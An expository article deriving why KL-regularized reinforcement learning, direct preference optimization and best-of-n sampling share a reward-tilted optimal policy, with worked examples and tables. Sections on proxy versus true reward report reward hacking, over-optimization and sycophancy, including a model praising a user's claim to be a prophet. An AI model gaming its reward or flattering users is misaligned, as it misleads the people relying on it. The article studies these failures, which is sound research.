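# The shared optimal policy of KL-regularized reinforcement learning, direct preference optimization and best-of-n sampling

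## Language models, rewards and three ways to steer a model

A large language model first learns to predict text. Prediction alone does not make it helpful or safe, so developers add a later stage that favours the responses people rate more highly. Three methods are common. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty retrains the model toward responses with a high score, minus a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) retrains the model on pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. Best-of-n sampling leaves the model unchanged, draws several responses and returns the one with the highest score. Although the procedures have little in common, in theory they all aim at the same or nearly the same distribution over responses, which is the original model's distribution with extra weight on responses that score well.

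The two training methods come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses human judgements to train models when nobody can write the goal as a formula. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), researchers first applied RLHF mostly to control problems, and ChatGPT made it widely known. Lambert writes that developers now usually start with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on prompts paired with good answers, and then combine several reward-based and preference-based methods.

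### A model as a distribution over responses

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it outputs a probability for each token that could come next. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) start from this fact in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. If the model gives the three tokens of a response probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the response has probability 0.18. A response of several hundred tokens has a tiny probability, so practitioners work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

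For a fixed prompt $x$, then, a model amounts to a probability distribution over complete responses $y$. Reinforcement learning has a word for such an object, a policy, and writes it $\pi(y \mid x)$. In most reinforcement learning an agent takes many actions in turn, and each one changes the situation it faces next. The standard treatment of language models is much simpler. Lambert describes the whole response as a single action, with one reward at the end and no next state to worry about. (Conversations over many turns strain this picture, and researchers sometimes model them as longer sequences of actions.)

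The reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the model before steering. It is usually a model that has been through supervised fine-tuning, so it already writes fluently and follows instructions. Both training methods measure how far the trained model has moved from it, and best-of-n draws its samples from it.

### Measuring how far a policy has moved

KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one distribution differs from another. For a policy and its reference it is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of the log ratio of their probabilities, which equals the difference between the two logarithms:

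$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\big[\ln \pi(y \mid x) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. Steering raises A's probability to 0.9 and lowers B's to 0.1. The divergence is then $0.9 \ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 \ln(0.1/0.5) \approx 0.529 - 0.161$, or about 0.37 nats. If steering had left the probabilities unchanged, both ratios would equal one and the divergence would be zero.

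If the reference policy had given A a probability of only 0.01, the KL divergence of the same steered policy from it would be about 3.82 nats, roughly ten times as large. Making a rare response common produces a large divergence, and the divergence is infinite if the steered policy gives any probability to a response that the reference policy gives none. KL divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions. In the first example, averaging under the reference policy instead gives 0.51 nats, so KL divergence is not a distance in the strict sense, although practitioners often call it one.

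A real model has too many possible responses to sum over, so developers estimate the sum by drawing responses from the current policy and averaging the difference between the two log probabilities.

### From preferences to a reward

For many prompts there is no single right answer to train on, and people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. The training data therefore consists of preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several models. Asked whether it knew who the South African president is, Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and advised checking, since political positions change. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. The pair records only that choice, not how much better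 the answer was or whether the annotator chose it for the name or the advice.

To turn choices into numbers, researchers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x, y)$, and that the probability of preferring one response to another is the logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

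$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 0.5 probability of being preferred. A response whose reward is one point higher has a probability of 0.73, and one whose reward is three points higher has a probability of 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference in rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change it. We therefore can't learn from comparisons whether a response is good in absolute terms, only whether it is better than another response to the same prompt.

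The assumption is strong because the model, in its basic form, uses a single scale of rewards for all annotators, even if they want different things. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes that the formula also leaves out fatigue, expertise and the wording of the instructions, and calls the reward a modelling device, distinct from human values.

A reward model is a network fitted to such pairs. Developers typically take a language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number for a prompt and response. Training minimizes the average of $-\log \sigma(d)$, where $d$ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score. A pair ranked correctly by two points adds a loss of 0.13, while one ranked wrongly by two points adds 2.13, so mistakes dominate the training signal. The reward model can be far smaller than the policy. OpenAI's InstructGPT,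 from 2022, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and a policy with 175 billion.

### Proxy reward and true reward

A method optimizes a score called the proxy reward, which is meant to measure a quality called the true reward. The two differ for ordinary reasons. Zhao imagines a rater who compares two answers to a medical question and prefers the more cautious one to a shorter one that omits a critical caveat. That single label does not determine how much the rater valued caution, or how the same person would judge two longer answers. The reward model has to infer the rest from other comparisons, and it extrapolates when answers are far from its training data. If the rejected responses are all obviously bad, a model trained on the pairs may learn about format or refusal but little about subtle falsehoods.

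*Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) defines reward hacking as behaviour that satisfies the stated objective without achieving the intended result. This requires no intent to cheat, since any process that searches hard for high scores will tend to find responses that the reward model overrates, if such responses exist. Lambert describes a test from Anthropic's early work in which researchers split a preference dataset in half and fitted a separate reward model to each half. They trained a policy against one reward model and tracked its score on the other. The two scores rose together at first, but after roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first no longer carried over to the second. The second reward model was also a proxy, so the test probably missed any errors the two models shared.

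Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is an example of this problem in a product. After an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025, a user told the model that they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", and the model praised the claim. According to Lambert, this can happen because preference data puts too much weight on supportive, confident answers and too little on accurate ones. A method that fits such data closely will produce a model with the same bias.

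### The three procedures

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty needs a set of prompts, a reward model and a frozen copy of the reference policy. The policy in training writes a response to each prompt, and the reward model scores it. The training program then subtracts a penalty from the score, equal to a coefficient $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of the response's probability under the current policy to its probability under the reference policy. An optimization algorithm changes the policy's weights to make responses with a high net score more likely. Early large systems usually used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits the size of each update. The updated policy then writes new responses, and the process repeats. Training takes a lot of computation because it requires constant sampling and, with PPO, another network to predict future reward. After training, generating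 a response takes no more computation than it did with the original model, and the reward model is no longer needed.

On average over responses, this procedure tries to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The coefficient $\beta$ is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence. In the two-response example, let A have a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0. Raising the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 0.4 to the expected reward. The penalty for this change is 0.37 at $\beta = 1$, slightly less than the gain, but 0.74 at $\beta = 2$, where the change lowers the expected reward minus the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing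 onto a single high-scoring answer.

DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in the same paper, needs preference pairs and the reference policy but no separate reward model. For each response in a pair, the training program computes the log of the ratio between its probability under the current policy and its probability under the reference policy. It then adjusts the weights to raise the chosen response's log ratio relative to the rejected one's, with the largest adjustments on pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. This is a classification problem on a fixed dataset, and the model generates no responses during training. Ideally, the pairs come from the reference policy, but many developers reuse public datasets whose responses came from other models. Training is much simpler than with PPO and takes much less compute, and the finished model again needs the same compute per response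 as the original. Reward hacking can still occur without a reward model. Lambert notes that methods of this kind remain prone to over-optimization, which is unsurprising because they learn from the same imperfect labels.

Best-of-n sampling steers a language model without training it. For each prompt, the system draws $n$ independent responses from the reference policy, scores them with a reward model and returns the one with the highest score. If four responses score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user sees the first. The returned responses follow their own distribution, which has a well-defined KL divergence from the reference policy. Raising $n$ steers the model more strongly, much as lowering $\beta$ does in training. Every answer requires $n$ generations and $n$ scorings, but a developer whose preferences change only has to update the reward model, as Ichihara and colleagues point out. But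 a larger $n$ can also make the results worse. Ichihara and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Dubois and colleagues in which best-of-n got worse once $n$ went above 16, when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong, which is about the rate of disagreement among real annotators.

### One target, different results

The claim that the three methods share a target depends on certain conditions. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows that reinforcement learning on a fitted reward model and DPO reach the same ideal performance when data are unlimited, optimization is exact, and the reward and policy models can both represent what they are supposed to learn. Best-of-n matches the target only approximately. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) describes it as close to the target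 in the limit, for bounded rewards and under further regularity assumptions.

Systems built with these three methods can still differ substantially in practice. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) compares the reward that several methods gained with the most that any method could gain at the same KL divergence. Best-of-n was at or near that limit for every $n$. Policies trained with PPO, or with the related method GRPO, achieved only a fraction of the possible gain at every level of divergence tested. These results show that methods with a common target can produce different models. They measure proxy reward rather than safety, however, so they leave open where a difference in safety could come from when all three methods aim at the same distribution.

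## The optimal policy of KL-regularized reinforcement learning

The optimal policy for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is the reward-tilted distribution. For each prompt, the probability of a response is its probability under the reference policy times exp(reward/β), divided by a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. A short algebraic proof shows that this policy scores higher on the penalized objective than any other. It also gives the exact amount by which every other policy falls short.

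### Deriving the optimum

Fix a prompt $x$ and leave it out of the notation. The policy $\pi$ may be any probability distribution over responses, and the goal is to maximize the expected reward minus the penalty:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Combine the two sums and take $-\beta$ outside:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \left[ \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \frac{r(y)}{\beta} \right]$$

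Since $r(y)/\beta$ is the logarithm of $\exp(r(y)/\beta)$, the bracket is a single logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp(r(y)/\beta)}$$

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. In general it sums to some other number $Z$, the partition function, and dividing by $Z$ gives the reward-tilted distribution $\pi^*$:

$$Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp(r(y)/\beta), \qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp(r(y)/\beta)}{Z}$$

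Now replace the denominator with $Z\,\pi^*(y)$ and split the logarithm. The probabilities $\pi(y)$ sum to one, so the part with $Z$ contributes $\beta \ln Z$:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The policy appears only in the last term. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. This follows from the inequality $\ln u \le u - 1$, applied to $u = \pi^*(y)/\pi(y)$ and averaged under $\pi$. The maximum of the objective is therefore $\beta \ln Z$, and only $\pi^*$ reaches it.

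Dymetman (2026) points out in *Exponential families from a single KL identity* that the argument uses only this property of KL divergence and requires no calculus. Many papers instead add a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to one, set the derivative with respect to each probability to zero and solve for that probability. *EXACT* (2026) gives this derivation in full. The objective is strictly concave, so the solution is unique. This method produces the same formula but gives no information about policies other than the best one.

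*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that the overall training objective is an average of separate problems, one per prompt, so the best overall policy follows the tilted distribution on every prompt. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the optimal policy, because it multiplies the numerator and $Z$ by the same factor. Preference comparisons leave this constant undetermined, but the optimal policy does not depend on it.

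### The shortfall identity

Subtracting the objective of any policy from the maximum gives

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

A policy's penalized reward falls short of the maximum by exactly β times the policy's KL divergence from the optimal policy, whereas the penalty uses its KL divergence from the reference policy. Maximizing the penalized reward therefore means minimizing the KL divergence from a fixed target distribution. If a restricted class of models cannot represent that target, the best model in the class is the one with the smallest KL divergence from it.

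Nobody can compute $Z$ for a real language model, because the sum runs over every possible response, but we can still use the identity to compare policies. If two training runs use the same reward, reference policy and β = 0.1, and one achieves an objective 0.02 higher, $Z$ cancels in the comparison. That run's policy is therefore 0.2 nats closer to the optimum in KL divergence, averaged over prompts, though its absolute distance remains unknown.

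A small shortfall guarantees a small KL divergence from the optimum only when β is not too small. If the optimum splits its probability equally between two good answers and the trained policy always gives the first, the policy's KL divergence from the optimum is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. At β = 1 the shortfall is 0.69 units of reward. At β = 0.01 it is only 0.007, which noise in the reward estimates could easily hide, even though the policy never gives the second answer.

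### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the unnormalized weights are

- A: $0.5 \times e^0 = 0.500$
- B: $0.3 \times e^1 \approx 0.815$
- C: $0.2 \times e^2 \approx 1.478$

Their sum is $Z \approx 2.793$. Dividing by it gives the optimal probabilities, about 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. The optimal policy has an expected reward of 1.350 and a KL divergence of 0.323 nats from the reference policy, so its objective value is 1.027, which equals $\ln Z$.

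Three other policies illustrate the identity: the unchanged reference policy, one that always answers C, and one that answers C with probability 1/2 and otherwise draws from the reference policy.

| Policy | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from reference | Objective | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.700 | 0 | 0.700 | 0.327 |
| Always C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.000 | 1.609 | 0.391 | 0.637 |
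| Coin flip | 0.250 | 0.150 | 0.600 | 1.350 | 0.382 | 0.968 | 0.059 |
| Reward-tilted | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 1.350 | 0.323 | 1.027 | 0 |

Always answering C earns the most reward but has a lower objective than leaving the model unchanged. The coin flip earns the same expected reward as the optimum but has a larger penalty, because it reduces the probabilities of A and B by the same proportion even though B is better than A. In each row, the last column equals the KL divergence from the tilted distribution, since β = 1.

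B's probability falls slightly, from 0.300 to 0.292, although its reward is above the reference policy's average of 0.7. Taking the logarithm of the formula explains why:

$$\ln \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \frac{r(y) - \beta \ln Z}{\beta}$$

A response becomes more likely only if its reward exceeds $\beta \ln Z$, which here is 1.027.

A language model writes one token at a time, so it needs a version of this rule for single tokens. Suppose A begins with "No", while B and C begin with "Yes", and the reference policy starts with "Yes" half the time. The average of exp(reward/β) over the ways the reference policy would finish a response that begins with "Yes" is about 4.587. Dividing this by $Z$, the average over all responses, gives 1.642, so the optimal policy starts with "Yes" with probability 0.5 × 1.642 = 0.821. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram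 and Rameshwar, 2026) derives a look-ahead factor of this kind for models in which each token depends on a limited stretch of earlier text and rewards add up along the response. The optimum is therefore an ordinary next-token distribution in principle, but computing it directly would require averaging over every possible continuation at each step. Training a network to approximate it avoids that computation.

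### How the optimum changes with β

With the same three responses, different values of β give the following optima.

| β | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.465 | 0.308 | 0.227 | 0.762 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 0.325 | 0.322 | 0.353 | 1.028 | 0.084 |
| 1 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 1.350 | 0.323 |
| 0.5 | 0.037 | 0.163 | 0.801 | 1.764 | 0.915 |
| 0.1 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 | 2.000 | 1.609 |

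As β grows, every factor exp(reward/β) approaches one and the optimal policy approaches the reference policy. As β approaches zero, the probability concentrates on the response with the highest reward. The KL divergence then levels off at $\ln(1/0.2)$, or 1.609 nats, because the reference policy gives that response a fifth of the time. For a long response that the reference policy almost never writes, the limit can be hundreds of nats.

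The ratio between two probabilities in the optimum has an even simpler form, because $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this ratio to question the common belief that the penalty preserves the variety of the original model's answers. At a small β such as 0.001, even a slight difference in reward becomes a very large difference in probability, so the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on a single answer. When two responses have the same reward, as often happens if the reward depends only on whether an answer is correct, their probability ratio stays what it was in the reference policy. If the reference policy gives one correct solution a hundred times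 as often as another, the optimal policy does too, whatever the value of β.

A response's probability under the optimal policy may be positive but too small to matter. At β = 0.1 in the example, A has a probability of about five in a billion, so a user would never see it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) correctly proves that the optimum gives every response some probability if the reference policy does. It concludes that the policy cannot collapse, which appears to contradict the result above, but the proof allows probabilities as small as A's. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore raise the reward for good responses that the reference policy rarely gives, so that the optimum spreads its probability evenly over good responses. They report more varied output with no loss of quality in tests on language models and on a model that designs molecules.

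### When the formula holds

The derivation requires β to be positive. At β = 0 there is no penalty, and any policy that gives only top-scoring responses is optimal, so the solution may not be unique. If β were negative, the objective would favour moving away from the reference policy, and the tilted distribution would minimize the objective rather than maximize it.

The optimal policy also gives zero probability to any response that has zero probability under the reference policy, whatever its reward, because the KL divergence would otherwise be infinite. A language model's output layer gives every token some probability, so exact zeros arise mainly when the sampling procedure cuts off unlikely tokens. But very small probabilities have much the same effect. If one response is $10^{20}$ times less likely than another under the reference policy, its reward must be 46β higher for the two to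 be equally likely under the optimal policy.

Finally, $Z$ must be finite. Dymetman notes that it always is if the number of responses is finite or the rewards have an upper limit. A model with a maximum response length satisfies this condition, but a bounded reward can still have such extreme values that it behaves like an unbounded one. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study this case in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They call a reward distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of a very high reward falls more slowly than any exponential. Such a distribution makes $Z$ infinite for every β.

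They prove that with such a reward, a policy can reach any expected reward at a KL divergence as close to zero as we like. Suppose the chance that a response from the reference policy scores above $t$ is $1/t^3$. Raising that chance to $1/t$ adds about one unit to the expected reward, whatever $t$ is. The KL divergence of this change is about 0.013 nats at $t = 1{,}000$ and only about 0.00003 at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. The penalized objective then has no maximum, and the penalty doesn't keep the policy near the reference in any useful sense. Almost all the extra reward comes from extremely rare responses, which could score highly because of errors in the reward model.

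To find out whether real reward models behave this way, Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones, based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B. The Starling model's rewards for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normally distributed, which implies a light tail. The Starling model's scores on random tokens were harder to classify. They also ran an automated search for high-scoring token sequences. Llama 7B-chat would almost never write the sequences it found, so a policy that used the best of them 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of over 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in expected reward. These results are reassuring about the two models, but both are small and other reward models could have heavier tails.

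### A penalty and a hard limit

Some work replaces the penalty with a limit and maximizes expected reward over policies whose KL divergence from the reference policy is at most $\Delta$. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian et al., 2024) shows that the solution is again a reward-tilted distribution, with the strength of the tilt chosen so that the KL divergence equals $\Delta$. Balasundaram and Rameshwar obtain the same form for the case they study.

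The shortfall identity gives a short proof. Choose β so that $\pi^*$ has a KL divergence of exactly $\Delta$ from the reference policy, and rearrange the identity to isolate the expected reward of any other policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \beta\,\big[\Delta - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

For a policy within the budget, both subtracted terms are zero or positive, so its expected reward cannot exceed that of $\pi^*$. In the three-response example, a budget of 0.323 nats gives the same solution as a penalty with β = 1. A budget of 1.609 nats or more has no effect on the solution, which is to answer C every time. The penalized solution approaches this policy only as β approaches zero.

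The equation also implies, as Dymetman shows, that among all policies with a given expected reward, the tilted distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the reference policy. This is why the coin flip in the table had a divergence of 0.382 nats, while the tilted distribution achieved the same reward with 0.323. Yang and colleagues use the equation to show that if a policy stays within the budget and its expected reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible, its KL divergence from the optimum is at most $\epsilon/\beta$. Any method with a nearly optimal trade-off between reward and divergence must therefore produce nearly this distribution, even if it was not designed with the formula in mind. The guarantee weakens as β falls. A reward gap of 0.01 allows a divergence from the optimum of up to 0.01 nats at β = 1, but up to 1 nat at β = 0.01.

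A penalty and a limit can differ in how they treat different prompts. With a single β, the policy hardly moves on a prompt where all responses have similar rewards. A separate limit for each prompt gives each one its own β, and the optimum uses the full budget even when the differences in reward are trivial. A limit on the average over prompts avoids this and corresponds to one shared β. According to Kwa and colleagues, developers often adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target, which makes the penalty behave somewhat like a limit. (Some recent training recipes have no explicit KL penalty at all.)

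### The Bayesian reading

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence and normalizes the result. The reference policy is the prior, exp(reward/β) is the likelihood, and the tilted distribution is the posterior. $Z$ is the overall probability of the evidence.

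Korbak and colleagues assume that rewards are never positive, because a likelihood cannot exceed one. If rewards are bounded, subtracting a constant ensures this without changing the optimal policy. In the three-response example, subtracting 2 gives rewards of −2, −1 and 0 and likelihoods of about 0.135, 0.368 and 1. One could then sample from the optimal policy without any training by drawing a response from the reference policy, keeping it with a probability equal to its likelihood, and otherwise drawing again. This takes about 2.6 draws on average in the example, but it could take impractically many for a long response and a demanding reward.

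The reading is most natural when the reward is the logarithm of a probability. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a reward equal to the log probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, the optimum is exactly the reference policy's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Training with the KL penalty then corresponds to variational inference, a standard technique for finding the distribution in a given class that is closest to a posterior. The shortfall identity measures how far the current policy is from that posterior.

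Korbak and colleagues use this reading to argue that plain reward maximization is the wrong objective for a language model. Without a penalty, the optimal policy always gives the highest-scoring response, or divides its probability among several if they tie. Better exploration or a perfect reward would not help, because the objective has no term for preserving the rest of the distribution. They cite studies of translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation in which maximizing reward made text less fluent or less varied. They also cite generative distributional control, which reduces a slightly different divergence from a target distribution, is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, and performs about as well as KL-regularized training. From this they conclude that the KL-regularized method succeeds because it matches a distribution, not because it maximizes reward.

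Whether collapse is a fault depends on the task. Someone who wants one correct translation may be happy with a policy that always gives the best one, and a developer who wants ten different stories could reward variety. Korbak and colleagues concede part of this in a footnote, but reply that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and that the single most probable output is often poor. Their argument is strongest when the reward is imperfect, since a policy that gives only one answer depends entirely on the reward model having scored that answer correctly. The KL penalty does not remove the pressure toward a single answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces that pressure to the expected-reward term and describes the penalty as opposing it, so developers have to tune β with care. The table of β values shows that a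 posterior can be almost as concentrated as the policy produced by plain maximization.

The word "posterior" can also suggest more than the mathematics supports. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the likelihood comes from a model of how the evidence arose. In KL-regularized reinforcement learning, developers usually choose the exponential form by convention and set β by trial. Halving β has the same effect as doubling every reward, which squares the likelihood. If the reward model overrates flattery, the posterior gives flattering responses too much probability. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, note that any policy is optimal for a reward equal to β times the log ratio of its probabilities to those of the reference policy. Calling a trained model a posterior is therefore uninformative unless we specify the reward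 independently.

The reading also does not show that training reaches the posterior. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a given network may be unable to represent it. They add that their account does not explain why expected reward in Anthropic's experiments rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, and that it gives little help in choosing training settings. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping training at a chosen KL divergence. The formula describes only the distribution over outputs, so it does not settle whether such training produces a predictor conditioned on good behaviour.

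### Earlier work

The exponential form is much older than language models. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, with reward in place of negative energy and β in place of temperature. Dymetman traces its use in control theory to Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, who studied problems with a penalty for KL divergence from the system's uncontrolled behaviour. Ziebart derived the same form in 2010 for reinforcement learning with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out a policy's choices are. This is the special case of a uniform reference policy, for which the KL penalty equals an entropy bonus plus a constant.

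A 2018 review by Levine collected many of these results under the name "control as inference". *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), which repeats the proof for an agent's whole sequence of states, credits that literature and notes that the same mathematics justifies variational inference. According to Dymetman, language model researchers largely rediscovered the formula. Khalifa and colleagues used exponential target distributions for controlled text generation in 2021. Korbak and colleagues gave their Bayesian interpretation in 2022, and Rafailov and colleagues used the closed form to derive DPO in 2023.

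## Why direct preference optimization has the same optimum

With unlimited data and an unrestricted policy, DPO's best solution is also the reward-tilted distribution, even though DPO uses no reward model. Every policy is optimal for some reward, as shown in the Bayesian reading. DPO adjusts the policy so that this reward fits human preferences, and the trained policy is therefore optimal for the fitted reward.

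### From the optimal policy to a loss

Solving the closed form for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

The first term needs only two probabilities, which language models compute easily. The second contains $Z$, which nobody can compute for a real model. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and $\beta \ln Z(x)$ is the same for both. It cancels:

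$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right)$$

Rafailov and colleagues replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and choose the weights that make the observed labels most probable. They call β times a response's log ratio its implicit reward:

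$$\hat r_\theta(y) = \beta\,\big[\ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

With $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(y_w) - \hat r_\theta(y_l)\big)\big]$$

This is the loss for training a reward model, with the implicit reward in place of the reward model's score.

The $\beta \ln Z$ terms cancel only between responses to the same prompt. If a rater compared answers to two different prompts, the difference between the two values of $\beta \ln Z$ would remain. The terms also cancel in rankings of more than two responses under the Plackett–Luce model, which generalizes Bradley–Terry. Yamashita and colleagues use this to train on partial rankings of computer programs, where one program counts as better only if it passes every test the other passes and at least one more.

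### What the loss favours

Suppose the chosen response has a log probability of −40 under the policy and −42 under the reference policy, while the rejected response has −55 and −52. The log ratios are 2 and −3. At β = 0.1, a common setting, the difference in implicit reward is 0.5. We call this difference the margin, and here it gives a loss of 0.47 for the pair.

Each training step raises the log probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight proportional to $\sigma(-\text{margin})$. Training starts from the reference policy, where every margin is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. The weight falls to about 0.05 at a margin of 3 and rises to about 0.95 at a margin of −3. When Rafailov and colleagues tried unlikelihood training, which raises and lowers the same log probabilities without this weighting, their summarization model produced little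 except the word "when", over and over.

The loss depends only on the margin, so the policy can reduce it by making both responses less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. A low loss also doesn't require the chosen response to be more probable than the rejected one. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with β = 0.1. The implicit reward was higher for the chosen response in 72% of validation pairs, but the policy gave that response the higher probability in only 49.5%.

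Such a gap can occur even when training succeeds. In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C, raters prefer B to A 73% of the time. At β = 2 the optimal policy still gives A a slightly higher probability than B, 0.325 against 0.322, because the reference policy strongly favoured A.

### Proof that the optimum is the same

The result requires four conditions. The labels must follow the Bradley–Terry model with finite rewards, and the reference policy must give every response a positive probability. For each prompt, the comparisons must link all the responses, directly or through other responses. The policy must also be able to represent any probability distribution over responses.

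Take two responses $y$ and $y'$. Let $p$ be the probability that a rater prefers $y$, and let $d$ be the margin of $y$ over $y'$. With unlimited labels, the average loss on this pair is

$$-p \ln \sigma(d) - (1-p) \ln\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)$$

This equals the entropy of the label, which training cannot change, plus the KL divergence between the true preference probabilities and the predicted ones. The divergence is zero only if $\sigma(d) = p$, so the best margin is the log-odds of the preference:

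$$d = \ln \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds that $y$ is preferred to $y'$ are $r(y) - r(y')$. The implicit reward of the reward-tilted distribution is $r - \beta \ln Z$. The constant $\beta \ln Z$ cancels in the difference between two responses, so the difference in implicit reward equals these log-odds for every pair. The reward-tilted distribution therefore minimizes the loss on every pair, and no other policy can have a lower average loss.

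Could a different policy do equally well? It would need the same margin on every compared pair. Since the comparisons link all responses, its implicit reward could differ from $r$ only by a constant $c$, which gives

$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp(r(y)/\beta)\, \exp(c/\beta)$$

The probabilities must sum to one, which forces $\exp(c/\beta)$ to equal $1/Z$. The policy is therefore the reward-tilted distribution, and the minimizer is unique.

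The proof doesn't require raters to compare every pair, because comparing A with B and B with C fixes the margin between A and C. The proof also doesn't depend on how often each comparison occurs or which model wrote the responses. But the loss doesn't determine the probability of a response that never appears in a comparison.

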